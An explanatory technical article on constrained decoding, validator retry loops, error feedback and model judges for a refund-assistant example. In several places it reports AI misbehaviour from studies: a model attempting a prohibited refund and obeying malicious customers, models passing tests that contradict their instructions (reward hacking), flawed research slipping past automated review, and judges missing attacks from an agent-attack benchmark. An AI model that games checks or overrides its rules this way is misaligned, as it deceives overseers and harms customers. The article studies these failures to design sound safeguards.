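These corrections matter most when a model often breaks the rule. If nearly every likely reply is valid, h(v) is close to 1 for the likely tokens, and masking and resampling give almost the same results. In *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, Lipkin and LeBrun (2025) similarly find that their sampler needs fewer checks when the constrained and unconstrained distributions are close, so it runs faster with stronger models.

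### What a schema guarantee leaves out

According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, constrained decoding removes the need to retry after schema violations. Anthropic offers the same enforcement for tool-call inputs, which is what the refund assistant needs. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* distinguishes this kind of guarantee from the older JSON mode, which ensures valid JSON but not the right fields.

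The guarantee covers only the parts of the schema that the service supports. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* lists numerical limits and string lengths as unsupported. The shop's type restricts `amount` to between 1 and 100, but a decoder without numerical limits would let the model write 1,000. Databricks' *Structured outputs* lists a similar gap for length and size limits, and a maximum of 64 keys per schema. dottxt's *Supported JSON Schema Features* describes a safer policy, where a request fails with an error if its schema contains an unsupported keyword. If a service ignores such keywords instead, the developer may not notice until a bad value arrives.

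Geng and colleagues measured these gaps in early 2025 on about 10,000 real schemas. They recorded how many schemas each system accepted and how many it then produced a valid output for. This table shows the results for two sets of schemas from public code on GitHub.

| System | Easy: accepted | Easy: valid output | Hard: accepted | Hard: valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 100% | 65% | 100% | 13% |
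| Guidance | 90% | 86% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 85% | 75% | 61% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 91% | 79% | 69% | 28% |
| Outlines | 86% | 59% | 47% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 30% | 29% | 9% | 9% |
| Gemini | 8% | 7% | under 1% | under 1% |

OpenAI's service rejected most schemas but almost always complied with those it accepted. XGrammar accepted many hard schemas but then failed to produce output that matched them. In a separate test of individual schema features, XGrammar let through invalid data in 38 of 45 categories, and Guidance did so in one. The open frameworks ran with a very small model, and timeouts counted as failures, which hurt Outlines' results in particular. The benchmark was released through the Guidance project, so Guidance's lead should be treated with some caution. The percentages are nearly two years old and the software has changed, but current documentation still lists unsupported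 features.

Even a fully supported schema doesn't guarantee a complete reply. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* guarantees a match only if the model doesn't refuse and the reply doesn't stop early. In OpenAI's example, a refusal has its own field and the finish reason is the ordinary "stop", so a program that checks only the finish reason would miss it. A mask can also permit endless text. Parys and colleagues mention models that keep opening brackets and never finish. A length limit then ends the reply, leaving the program with a fragment.

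Finally, the decoder can't check a call against the shop's ledger, so the shop still needs a validator and a fallback. Constrained decoding should reduce how often they are used.

### Does a required format make answers worse?

In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam and colleagues found that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in JSON, XML or YAML, and that stricter restrictions did more harm. Will Kurt of dottxt, which develops constrained-decoding software, replied that the study's prompts and schemas were poor. Geng and colleagues then tested Llama 3.1 8B on three reasoning tasks, using a format that put a reasoning field before the answer. Constrained decoding never lowered accuracy. On grade-school math, it raised accuracy from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%, depending on the framework.

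*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. Six models with downloadable weights scored 61.5% on average when they answered freely, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when a mask also enforced it, so most of the loss came from the request. The mask raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% but didn't improve the answers.

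Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or nothing on average when the prompt asked for a format. But GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on math problems when a mask enforced XML. It filled the answer field with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problems.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, reports a much larger loss for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 88.7% to 52.5% on hard math problems. Fan's prompt required a long JSON object with many fields, and many replies hit the length limit before giving an answer. That probably explains most of the disagreement with Lee and colleagues, whose schemas were simple. Truncation doesn't explain all of the losses, though. GPT-4o-mini dropped from 62.3% to 34.3%, and a loss of 28 points remained when Fan quadrupled the limit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% either way.

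Fan found that forcing GPT-4o-mini to answer through a function call cut its accuracy from 60% to 10%, because it wrote only the arguments and no reasoning. When the model could choose whether to call the function, it mostly didn't, and scored 57%.

Both papers recommend letting the model reason first and format afterwards. In Lee and colleagues' version, the model answers freely and a second call reformats the answer. Compared with one-step formatting, this significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in 2. In Fan's version, Haiku recovered to 82.0%. The shop could do the same by letting the model discuss the broken lamp in ordinary text and constraining only the refund call. The loss from constraining the format may be small here, because filling in a refund is much easier than competition math and the leading models of late 2026 are stronger than any of those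 tested. Some loss is still possible, since Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 fewer of 133 competition problems when it had to use JSON.

### Agent-C: rules about earlier calls

A schema describes one output, but some of the shop's rules concern a series of tool calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that checks such rules while the model is producing a tool call. A developer writes the rules in a small language with terms such as `Before`, `After` and `Forall`. One rule requires the assistant to identify the customer before it opens an order. Another requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card.

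For each call, Agent-C goes through these steps:

1. The model writes a tool name and arguments, and the program checks their types.
2. Agent-C looks up any outside facts the rules mention, such as how the customer paid.
3. It adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls, translates the record and the rules into a logical formula, and asks the solver Z3 whether some continuation could still satisfy the rules.
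4. If the answer is yes, the call goes ahead. Otherwise Agent-C discards it and the model tries again. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can delete the text back to the tool name and continue from there. Commercial services don't expose the full token probabilities, so for closed models it sends the whole prompt again.
5. If the budget runs out, Agent-C substitutes a call to `emit_error`, which changes nothing in the shop and gives the model an error message.

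Agent-C allows a call only if the solver returns yes, so a solver timeout blocks the call. `After` rules work differently, because the required call may still come later. If the model tries to end the conversation without making that call, Agent-C ends the run with an error.

Kamath and colleagues tested the system on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark that Palumbo and colleagues used. The table compares each model with and without Agent-C. A task counts as completed only if the assistant also followed the policy.

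| Model and tasks | Followed the policy: alone → with Agent-C | Completed the task: alone → with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
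| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

In one retail task, a customer insisted on a PayPal refund for an order paid by credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund even though its prompt prohibited it. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to a human. Across 17 retail tasks with malicious customers, the rate at which Sonnet carried out the harmful request fell from 29% to zero with Agent-C.

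The 100% figures mostly confirm that the software works as designed, since the paper proves that Agent-C releases only calls that comply with the written rules. The proof assumes that no other process changes the shop's data in the meantime, so it doesn't cover cases like the two simultaneous refunds of 60. The completion rates are more informative, because a system that blocked everything would also follow the policy. Completion rates rose in every row, although AgentSpec, a simpler rule checker, completed slightly more airline tasks (38.7%) than Agent-C with Qwen3-32B. Agent-C took 44% longer than the unrestricted model on ordinary tasks.

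Kamath and colleagues also tested two versions with Qwen3-8B. One deleted and rewrote part of a call during generation, and the other prompted the model again from the start. Both followed the policy every time because they share the same check before execution. Rewriting completed 42.1% of the retail tasks, compared with 36.5% for prompting again, and used about 40% fewer output tokens.

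## How often do retries succeed, and does feedback help?

Constrained decoding and a good prompt make rejections rarer, but some replies still fail. Suppose every attempt passes the validator with the same probability p, whatever happened on earlier attempts. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the loop gets an accepted reply with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

The program makes attempt j only if the first j − 1 attempts failed, which has probability (1 − p)^(j − 1). With no limit on attempts, the mean number of attempts is the sum of these probabilities, 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p. With a budget of k attempts, the sum has only the first k terms and equals (1 − (1 − p)^k)/p. For the customer in the last section who demanded 1,000, p was 0.109, so a loop with a budget of three makes about 2.7 calls on average.

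The chance p that a reply passes validation drops quickly as the required format grows. *Less Is More* (Oliveira, 2026), which describes an Android word game built around small language models that run on the phone, gives the arithmetic for replies with several fields. If each field is independently right 85% of the time, a reply with seven fields passes 32% of the time and one with two fields passes 72% of the time. Cutting the fields from seven to two reduces the mean number of attempts from 3.1 to 1.4.

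### Easy and hard inputs

The formula also assumes that all inputs are equally hard. Suppose 95% of the shop's requests pass with probability 0.95 per attempt and the other 5% never pass, perhaps because the customer insists on something the rules forbid and the model keeps proposing it. The first attempt then passes 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time. At that rate, the formula gives about 0.009% of requests failing all four attempts, but the actual figure is slightly more than 5%. The table shows this for 100,000 requests.

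| Attempts made | Still failing, according to the formula | Actually still failing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,750 | 9,750 |
| 2 | 951 | 5,238 |
| 3 | 93 | 5,012 |
| 4 | 9 | 5,001 |

After each round, requests that can't pass make up a larger share of those remaining. The second attempt passes 46% of the time, the third 4% and the fourth 0.2%. The loop makes about 120,000 calls, of which 20,000 go to the 5,000 requests that can't pass. A developer can check the logs for this pattern by comparing the pass rates of first, second and third attempts, which would be equal if the formula's assumption held.

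*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version. If each input has its own probability p of passing on each attempt, the share of inputs that pass within k attempts is 1 minus the average of (1 − p)^k over all inputs. This average is never smaller than (1 − p)^k calculated at the average p. Using the overall pass rate for every input therefore overestimates how many pass within k attempts, unless all inputs are equally hard or only one attempt is allowed.

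After many attempts, the share of inputs still failing depends on those with a very small probability p of success per attempt. If the density of inputs near p = 0 has the form c·p^(α − 1), the share still failing after k attempts is roughly proportional to k^(−α) for large k. With α = 0.5, halving the failures takes four times as many attempts. Meir and colleagues report that α was usually below 1 in earlier measurements on several models and datasets. When α is below 1, the mean number of attempts needed is infinite.

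*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) makes the same distinction between single problems and averages. On any one problem, the failure rate falls exponentially with the number of attempts, k, but the average over many problems falls only as a power of k. There was an exception when researchers repeatedly tried to get past Llama 3 8B's safety training. There was no long tail of requests with tiny success rates, and the average failure rate didn't follow a power law. A format check on refund calls may well resemble this exception more than a set of hard math problems, but the developer would have to measure it.

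If the shop works through a backlog overnight, it can try each problem once and move failures to the back of the queue. Meir and colleagues prove that, with independent attempts, this solves the most problems on a fixed number of calls. In their illustration, a program with eight problems and 120 attempts stays with each problem until it is solved, gets stuck on the third, and never reaches the other five. A customer waiting in a chat can't be moved to the back of a queue, so a low retry limit and a quick fallback make more sense there.

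Repeated attempts help when a model rarely, but sometimes, produces a correct answer. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) compared eight attempts by a 7-billion-parameter coding model with one attempt by a related 32-billion-parameter model. The smaller model generated its eight programs in parallel, and visible tests helped select one. Hidden tests then checked whether the selected program was correct.

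The smaller model outscored the larger one on three of four benchmarks, by 89.4% to 85.1%, 62.7% to 56.6%, and 27.5% to 27.1% on LiveCodeBench. On the fourth, it scored 77.8% to the larger model's 77.9%. Some LiveCodeBench tasks had no correct program even among many samples, so more attempts would not have helped with those.

### When the same prompt gives the same reply

All these calculations assume some randomness in the replies, which developers control with a setting called *temperature*. At higher temperatures, less probable tokens come up more often. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most probable token, so an unchanged prompt tends to return the same reply. If the first attempt fails, three more will usually fail too. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, advise against retrying at temperature zero without changing the input. Small numerical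 differences on a provider's servers can still occasionally change a reply, but a retry loop shouldn't depend on them.

A cache can have the same effect at any temperature. The rule engine that Handschuh and colleagues use stores every answer and returns it for identical requests, unless the program asks for a fresh one. A silent retry, which repeats the request without mentioning the failure, would get the rejected reply back.

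Developers can't always choose the temperature. Verma requested temperature zero from four of the nine models in the study introduced earlier. The other five (the three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8) don't accept the setting, so they ran at their providers' defaults.

### Verma's retry loop

Verma's program had the model list the people, places and other things in each question, gather facts about them, and then answer. Each of these three steps had its own schema and allowed up to three retries. Each retry added the rejected reply and the validation error to the conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for 878 of the 1,126 failures. Without Haiku, the failure rate falls from 28% to 9.3%.

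The first attempt failed in 704 steps, and a later attempt passed in 679 of them. For seven of the nine models, every failed step eventually passed. Haiku accounted for 24 of the 25 steps that used up their retries, and GPT-4o mini for the other one. Each of these 25 steps ended its run without an answer.

For Haiku, the independence formula fails in the other direction. None of its 475 first replies passed, so an estimate of p from first attempts would be zero, yet 451 of those steps passed later. The retries used a different prompt, which included the rejected reply and the error. We can work out the course of the loop from Verma's totals.

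| Attempt | Replies | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 475 | 0 | 475, all in code fences |
| 2 | 475 | 240 | 235, of which 165 in code fences |
| 3 | 235 | 91 | 144, all on length limits |
| 4 | 144 | 120 | 24, all on length limits |

The pass rate rose to 83% on the fourth attempt, whereas in the example with hopeless requests it fell towards zero. It probably rose because many of Haiku's replies had two faults and the program reported them one at a time, first the code fence (as invalid JSON) and then the length. Every reply on the fourth attempt followed a message about length, while most replies on the third followed a second message about invalid JSON. Haiku ran at temperature zero, so repeating the original prompt would probably have produced another fenced reply, which suggests that the messages helped. However, Verma had no comparison group that retried without them.

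In all 24 steps where Haiku ran out of retries, the same field exceeded the length limit on every attempt, starting with the JSON inside the first reply's code fence. In 23 of them, the program sent two messages about invalid JSON and only one about length, so the model had one chance to correct the length error that ended the run.

Across the nine models, 354 of the 1,101 retry messages reported only a parse error even though the fenced text contained another violation. Verma recommends removing the fence in code, validating the text inside and building the retry message from that result. The study didn't test how this would change later attempts, but removing the fence would have let 261 of Haiku's 475 first replies pass without a second call. Haiku averaged 9.36 calls per completed run, when three would have been enough if every reply had passed.

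Feedback that correctly identifies the error doesn't always help. GPT-4o mini's failed step broke an identifier-format rule that wasn't in the prompt. The error messages included the required pattern, but the model still didn't match it within its budget.

#### Rules that the natural answer breaks

The street-address identifier from the first section, `888_7th_avenue`, shows another reason failures cluster. The natural way to write this name breaks the rule about the first character, so a silent retry is likely to produce the same identifier. If the retry message includes the rule, the model can correct the identifier. All 34 steps in which a GPT-5.6 model failed its first attempt under the standard schema eventually passed.

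But both `building_888_7th_avenue` and `avenue_888_7th` satisfy the rule, so two requests about the same building may get different identifiers. A database that matches records by identifier would then store the building twice. To prevent this, the prompt would have to include instructions for converting such names.

Sometimes it is better to change the rule than to retry. When Verma allowed identifiers to begin with a digit, violations of that rule fell from four to none in a small comparison, though some identifiers were still too long. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 18 of 28 failures were texts over a length limit, often by a few dozen characters, such as notes of 251 to 315 characters where the schema allowed 250. Checking the same stored replies against higher limits reduced the failure rate from 15.7% to 5.6%. A limit that somebody picked for a notes field can probably be changed, unlike the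 shop's cap of 100. If many requests fail on one rule, a developer should look at the rule before allowing more retries.

### What an error message adds

DSPy's assertions returned errors to the model in 2023, when other researchers were having models criticize and revise their own answers without any outside check. Handschuh and colleagues summarize the later evidence. Huang and colleagues (2024) found that self-correction without an external signal lowered accuracy, and that reported gains had depended on using the correct answer to decide when to stop revising. A program in use doesn't have the correct answer, but it can have a validator. Kambhampati and colleagues (2024) raised the share of executable plans in one planning domain from about 12% to 82% by returning the errors a validator found to the model.

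How much a message helps depends on what it contains. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested four kinds of message on 50 small text-adventure games. Each game had three rooms, and the model had to win with a plan of up to four commands. If any command was illegal, the program sent the plan back with a message, for up to four calls in total. The table shows how many games each model solved.

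| Message after a rejection | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The validator's original error | 14 | 8 |
| Where the fault was and which command failed | 18 | 9 |
| The same, plus up to 12 legal commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same, plus up to 12 legal commands, in labeled fields | 36 | 29 |

In one game, the plan was to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command was illegal. The original error message only identified command 1 as not admissible (the program counted from zero). The fuller message listed the legal commands, including one to take the spork from the chest, and the next plan won the game.

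Almost all of the improvement came from the legal commands. Pointing to the fault barely helped, and labeled fields worked about as well as prose. Extra calls with only the original error added nothing. On a subset of 15 games, Qwen solved four and Llama two with either four calls or eight. These runs used the most probable token at each step, but Qwen showed the same ordering when sampling at a temperature of 0.3.

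The list tells the model something it didn't know about the state of the game. The result therefore suggests that a validator should return information the model lacks, but it doesn't show that models are good at learning from criticism. For the shop, "at most 40 is left on this order" should work better than "invalid amount". But a model that reads the first message may just propose 40, and the validator can't tell whether the customer is owed that much. A higher pass rate could therefore come with more wrong refunds, which the next section covers.

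Oliveira's word game offers more direct evidence that feedback helps, though without figures. The models often returned words of the wrong length. Retrying with a message such as "word has 7 letters but we asked for 5" produced noticeably more valid words than retrying without feedback. A model still often returned the rejected word again unless the prompt told it to avoid that word, so the program kept a list of rejected words and added it to each new prompt.

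Generating many puzzles in one session also made the hints repetitive, after three to seven puzzles depending on the model. Oliveira therefore started a new session every five puzzles, even though the model would no longer see earlier rejections. The game eventually took its words from a fixed list and used the model only for hints, which eliminated the length errors.

#### Evidence for silent retries

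JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, reached the opposite conclusion while testing how models search for good solutions. In one task, the model explores a tree and may only request nodes next to those it has visited. When it requested any other node, the program first retried silently, up to 20 times per game, and only then sent error messages, for up to five more attempts. The paper reports that silent retries worked better, because models often repeated an invalid request after seeing the error.

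This is one remark in an appendix, with no figures, and the procedure may have biased it. If the remark is based on these games, error messages were tried only on the hardest cases, after many silent retries had failed. Most of the models sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which also gave silent retries a fair chance of producing something new.

Still, the paper's main results make the explanation plausible. Models tended to stay near an early idea. Qwen2.5-7B reached 71% of the best possible score in a single 48-step run of the tree task. Dividing the same 48 steps among four separate runs and keeping the best result gave 96%. A rejected reply in the conversation might similarly keep the model near its first idea.

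The wording of the message can have this effect too. *GPTNT* (2026) tests models on a cooperative bomb-defusal game that continues while they play. Its program reports a malformed action on the model's next turn, along with the new state of the game, instead of retrying immediately. Messages phrased as instructions, such as "produce a valid action", led models to attempt the old action again, although the situation had changed. The shop could have the same problem if the ledger changes between attempts. A message like "correct the amount" could lead the model to repeat the old refund, even though another payment may have made it unnecessary.

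None of these papers gives figures for silent and informed retries on the same rejected outputs. An informed retry seems the better default when the temperature is zero, when the model's natural answer breaks a rule, or when the validator can list valid alternatives. A silent retry is reasonable when the fault looks accidental and replies vary. A developer with enough traffic could settle the question for one application by randomly assigning each rejected reply to one of the two methods and comparing pass rates and accepted answers.

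### Stopping when an error repeats

Handschuh and colleagues use the term *critique and repair* for a retry loop in which ordinary rules decide how to respond to each kind of failure. If the format is wrong, the program asks again and includes the faulty reply and the problem. If an action is not allowed, the program refuses it and gives the model the reason on its next turn. If the call itself failed, for example because the model didn't answer in time, the program stops and records the reason, so that nobody later mistakes a network fault for an unclear answer. Handschuh and colleagues also list replies that are plausible but wrong, which no check of the reply alone can detect.

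For format errors, the program numbers each new attempt and stores every reply and error. It stops at the maximum number of attempts, or earlier if the same error message comes back twice in a row. In the recorded example, a model had to write a rule in a formal language and left out the final full stop. The checker returned "expected '.'", and the second draft passed. In a small test of such drafts, stating the fix in the message raised the number repaired on the first request from 5 of 10 to 10 of 10.

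The stopping rule suits this design because the program builds each repair prompt from only the task, the last draft and the last error. If the draft and the error both repeat, so does the prompt, and at temperature zero the reply will too. The program can then skip the remaining attempts and go straight to the fallback.

The rule can also stop a loop too early. In Verma's study, 165 of Haiku's second replies were still in code fences, and the program reported invalid JSON again. A critique-and-repair loop that treated the two reports as the same message would have given up on all 165 steps. The published counts imply that 142 of these steps later passed, since no reply was fenced after the second attempt and only 23 of the steps ran out of retries. Verma's conversation grew with each attempt, so the third prompt differed from the second even though the error was the same. In a loop that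 keeps the history, it seems safer to stop only when both the error and the rejected reply repeat.

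## Does retrying let more bad outputs through?

Each retry gives the model another chance to pass the validator, including with a bad output. Suppose that on each attempt the output is good and accepted with probability g, bad and accepted with probability b, and rejected with probability r, so that g + b + r = 1.

The loop releases a bad output on attempt j if the validator rejects the first j − 1 attempts and then makes a false accept, which has probability r^(j − 1) × b. Adding these up over k attempts gives the chance of releasing a bad output:

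b(1 − r^k)/(1 − r).

The chance of releasing a good output is the same expression with g in place of b. The bad share of released outputs is therefore b/(g + b), however many attempts the loop allows. The table shows 10,000 requests with g = 0.05, b = 0.01 and r = 0.94.

| Retry budget | Good outputs released | Bad outputs released | Nothing released | Bad share of releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
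| 1 | 500 | 100 | 9,400 | 16.7% |
| 3 | 1,412 | 282 | 8,306 | 16.7% |
| 10 | 3,845 | 769 | 5,386 | 16.7% |
| No limit | 8,333 | 1,667 | 0 | 16.7% |

The chance that a request ends in a bad release rises from 1% with one attempt to about 7.7% with ten, and approaches 16.7% as the number of attempts grows. Each released refund is no more likely to be bad than before, but with ten attempts the shop pays almost eight times as many bad refunds. The extra refunds would otherwise have gone to staff as the fallback, so the fair comparison is with how often staff make mistakes on the same cases.

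False rejects can also raise the share of bad outputs. If the validator started rejecting half of the good outputs, g would fall to 0.025 and the bad share would rise to 28.6%, even though the validator would accept no more bad outputs per attempt. If b is zero, false rejects only add attempts. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) gives an example of false rejects from a common math test. The test's default scoring looks for a number after the words "The answer is", so it marks many correct answers wrong because they are worded differently.

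### Hard requests raise the bad share

The bad share stays constant only if every request has the same g and b. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed what happens when requests differ. They had models write short programs for two sets of coding tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the validator, then ran much larger test suites to find which accepted programs were correct. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also rounded them down to whole numbers, but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

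Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. This limits how much retrying can help. If a weak model's accepted programs are correct less often than a strong model's first attempts, no number of retries will let the weak model match the strong model's accuracy.

The bad share also rose with the number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues explain this with a model of easy and hard tasks, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. Easy tasks make up 58% of all tasks. Llama solves easy tasks 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values give the following results, as shares of all tasks.

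| Attempt | Good program accepted | Bad program accepted | Bad share of programs accepted on this attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 16% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 42% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 58% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 62% |

Easy tasks leave the loop early, and the model usually gets the remaining ones wrong. A program accepted on the third attempt or later is more likely to be bad than good. If the harm from a bad program equals the benefit from a good one, the loop should stop after two attempts, even if attempts are free.

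When a bad program was treated as four times as harmful as a good one was useful, the best maximum number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models tested. When the harm was set high enough, the best number was zero, so the model shouldn't have been used at all. The increase was much slower for some models than for others, and the paper doesn't explain why.

These models are old now. Iyengar (2026) refines the result in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, deriving a formula equivalent to the one above and testing it on published outputs from 26 models. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. These figures are the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, whereas Stroebl and colleagues' main result concerns the share of accepted programs that are wrong, so the two findings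 don't contradict each other.

Both can be true at once. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%. Then b is 0.9 × 0.015 = 0.0135 for the weak model and 0.1 × 0.31 = 0.031 for the strong one, but about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are bad, compared with about 3% of the strong model's. The better model makes fewer mistakes, but the ones it makes are harder to catch. A developer who measured a validator's error rates with last year's model therefore can't assume they apply to a new one.

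### When a rejection changes the next attempt

If the loop returns error messages to the model, g, b and r change from one attempt to the next. The chance of a bad release becomes b₁ + r₁b₂ + r₁r₂b₃ + …, where the subscripts number the attempts. Suppose the first attempt has the values used above. The last section's message, "at most 40 is left on this order", then leads the model to propose 40, whether or not the customer is owed that much. If the second attempt has g = 0.5, b = 0.3 and r = 0.2, the chance of a bad release within two attempts is 0.01 + 0.94 × 0.3, or about 29%. Without the message it would have been 1.9%.

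Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured a version of this in programming in *ImpossibleBench*. They changed the tests for coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, and told the models to follow the instructions. Any program that passed had therefore violated the instructions. On one set of these tasks, letting models submit several times with feedback raised the pass rate from 33% to 38%, averaged over all models. On the unmodified tasks, the pass rate rose from 80% to 83%. Feedback increased both g and b by similar amounts.

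Letting models flag a task for a human and stop cut the rate from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but reduced it much less for Claude Opus 4.1. The shop's assistant could have a similar option, so that it doesn't have to keep trying when it has no valid refund to propose.

Detailed feedback can let more bad outputs through than plain retries. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), flawed research eventually passed an automated review in 40.5% of cases with detailed feedback and in 20.3% with plain retries. Training on accepted outputs can have a more lasting effect. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes how a model rewarded for outputs that wrongly pass learns to produce more of them, so its average reward can rise while its real performance falls. A shop that fine-tunes its assistant on accepted refunds would face the same risk.

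### One false accept is enough to lose the guarantee

Under demonic nondeterminism, these probabilities don't matter. If the validator would accept even one bad string, the worst case is that the model returns it on the first attempt, whatever the retry budget. In the notation of the first section, L ⊆ A is then false, so the executor's assumption again depends on how the model behaves.

The shop can still guarantee part of the requirement. If exact code checks the cap and a model judges whether the lamp was broken, the cap holds for every possible reply. The claim that only customers with broken lamps get refunds holds with some probability, which the shop has to measure. Because of the cap, a false accept by the model costs at most 100 on one order.

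### How often do models misjudge?

Error rates for model judges vary so much that a developer can infer little about one task from a figure for another. Among the eight judge models whose verdicts Iyengar used, a randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of the right answers to competition math problems and 50.7% of the wrong ones. In a test on legal questions in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), the judge accepted only about 3% of the answers that human raters considered wrong, but rejected 15% of those they considered right. Many of the right answers it rejected lacked detail.

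Judges seem to accept bad outputs more often than they reject good ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60–65% of the errors made by the three best small judges were wrong answers accepted. *UDHRBench* (2026) asks models to spot human rights violations in replies. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable replies, in Fanar's case by about twenty to one. ChatGPT more often flagged acceptable replies.

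Asking several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In the math data, a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. Iyengar proves that, on a given task, extra verdicts increase the share of accepted answers that are wrong exactly when they multiply acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than acceptance of right answers. Here the factors were 1.052 for wrong answers and 1.026 for right answers.

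On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine verdicts cut false accepts by a quarter, and the share of questions that ended with a correct answer rose by up to 4.8 points. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found more shared errors, with the median of three language-model judges giving the same wrong rating in 73 of the 84 cases where a specialized rating model was wrong with high confidence.

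A developer can let any single judge block an output instead of requiring a majority. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) checks a proof several times and rejects it if any check finds an error. This improved the grading of proofs, while majority voting had almost no effect. Letting any judge block an output also causes more false rejects. If two judges each miss 20% of violations and each block 10% of acceptable refunds, together they miss 0% to 20% of violations and block 10% to 20% of acceptable refunds, depending on how much their errors overlap.

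### The trade-off between misses and false blocks

Many judges return a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the layer blocks. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out how well any such rule can do. *Miss* and *false block* are the paper's terms for a false accept and a false reject. Suppose a judge rates refund proposals like this:

| Risk rating | Share of violations | Share of compliant proposals |
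|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 5% |
| Medium | 30% | 25% |
| Low | 10% | 70% |

If the layer blocks only proposals rated high, it misses 40% of violations and blocks 5% of compliant proposals. If it also blocks those rated medium, it misses 10% of violations and blocks 30% of compliant proposals. To miss 25% of violations, it can block all the proposals rated high and a random half of those rated medium, which blocks 17.5% of compliant proposals.

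No other rule based on these ratings does better. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that the best rule blocks ratings in order, starting with those most common among violations relative to compliant proposals, until it reaches the permitted miss rate. Ray applies this to runtime checks and concludes that no code around the judge can improve on this curve without new information. For the shop, giving the judge the delivery photos would probably help more than adjusting the threshold.

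The curve describes a single decision. If a model proposes a violation at every step and the judge misses each with probability β independently, the chance that at least one gets through in H steps is 1 − (1 − β)^H. This is the release formula with g = 0. With a 5% miss rate, the chance that at least one of 20 violations gets through is 64%.

#### A certificate that may block everything

Ray also gives a method for choosing the threshold with a guarantee. The developer decides what risk δ of an unsafe episode is acceptable, where an *episode* is one run of up to H proposals. The method then works like this:

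1. Collect n examples of violations and have the judge score them.
2. Multiply n + 1 by δ/H and round down to a whole number, m.
3. Set the threshold at the m-th lowest score and block everything at or above it. If m is zero, block every proposal.

The chance of an unsafe episode is then at most δ, averaged over the possible sets of examples. This requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed, but the violations that occur in use must resemble the examples, as if both were drawn at random from the same pool. With δ = 5%, the method needs at least 19 examples to permit any proposal when each episode has one, and at least 199 when each has ten. With fewer examples, the guarantee still holds, but only because the system blocks every proposal.

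Ray tried this with 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents. Of these, 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were attackers' goals. The chance that a judge scored a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen request ranged from 66.0% to 85.8%, where guessing would give 50%. Larger models weren't consistently better.

When the target was to miss at most 5% of attacks, the method made all 23 judges block everything, because each half of the data contained too few attacks. At a 10% target, one of the better judges, Gemma 2 9B, missed 1.0% of attacks but blocked 78.0% of legitimate requests. At 20%, it missed 13.8% of attacks, but the upper confidence bound was 26.4%, so its true miss rate could be above the target.

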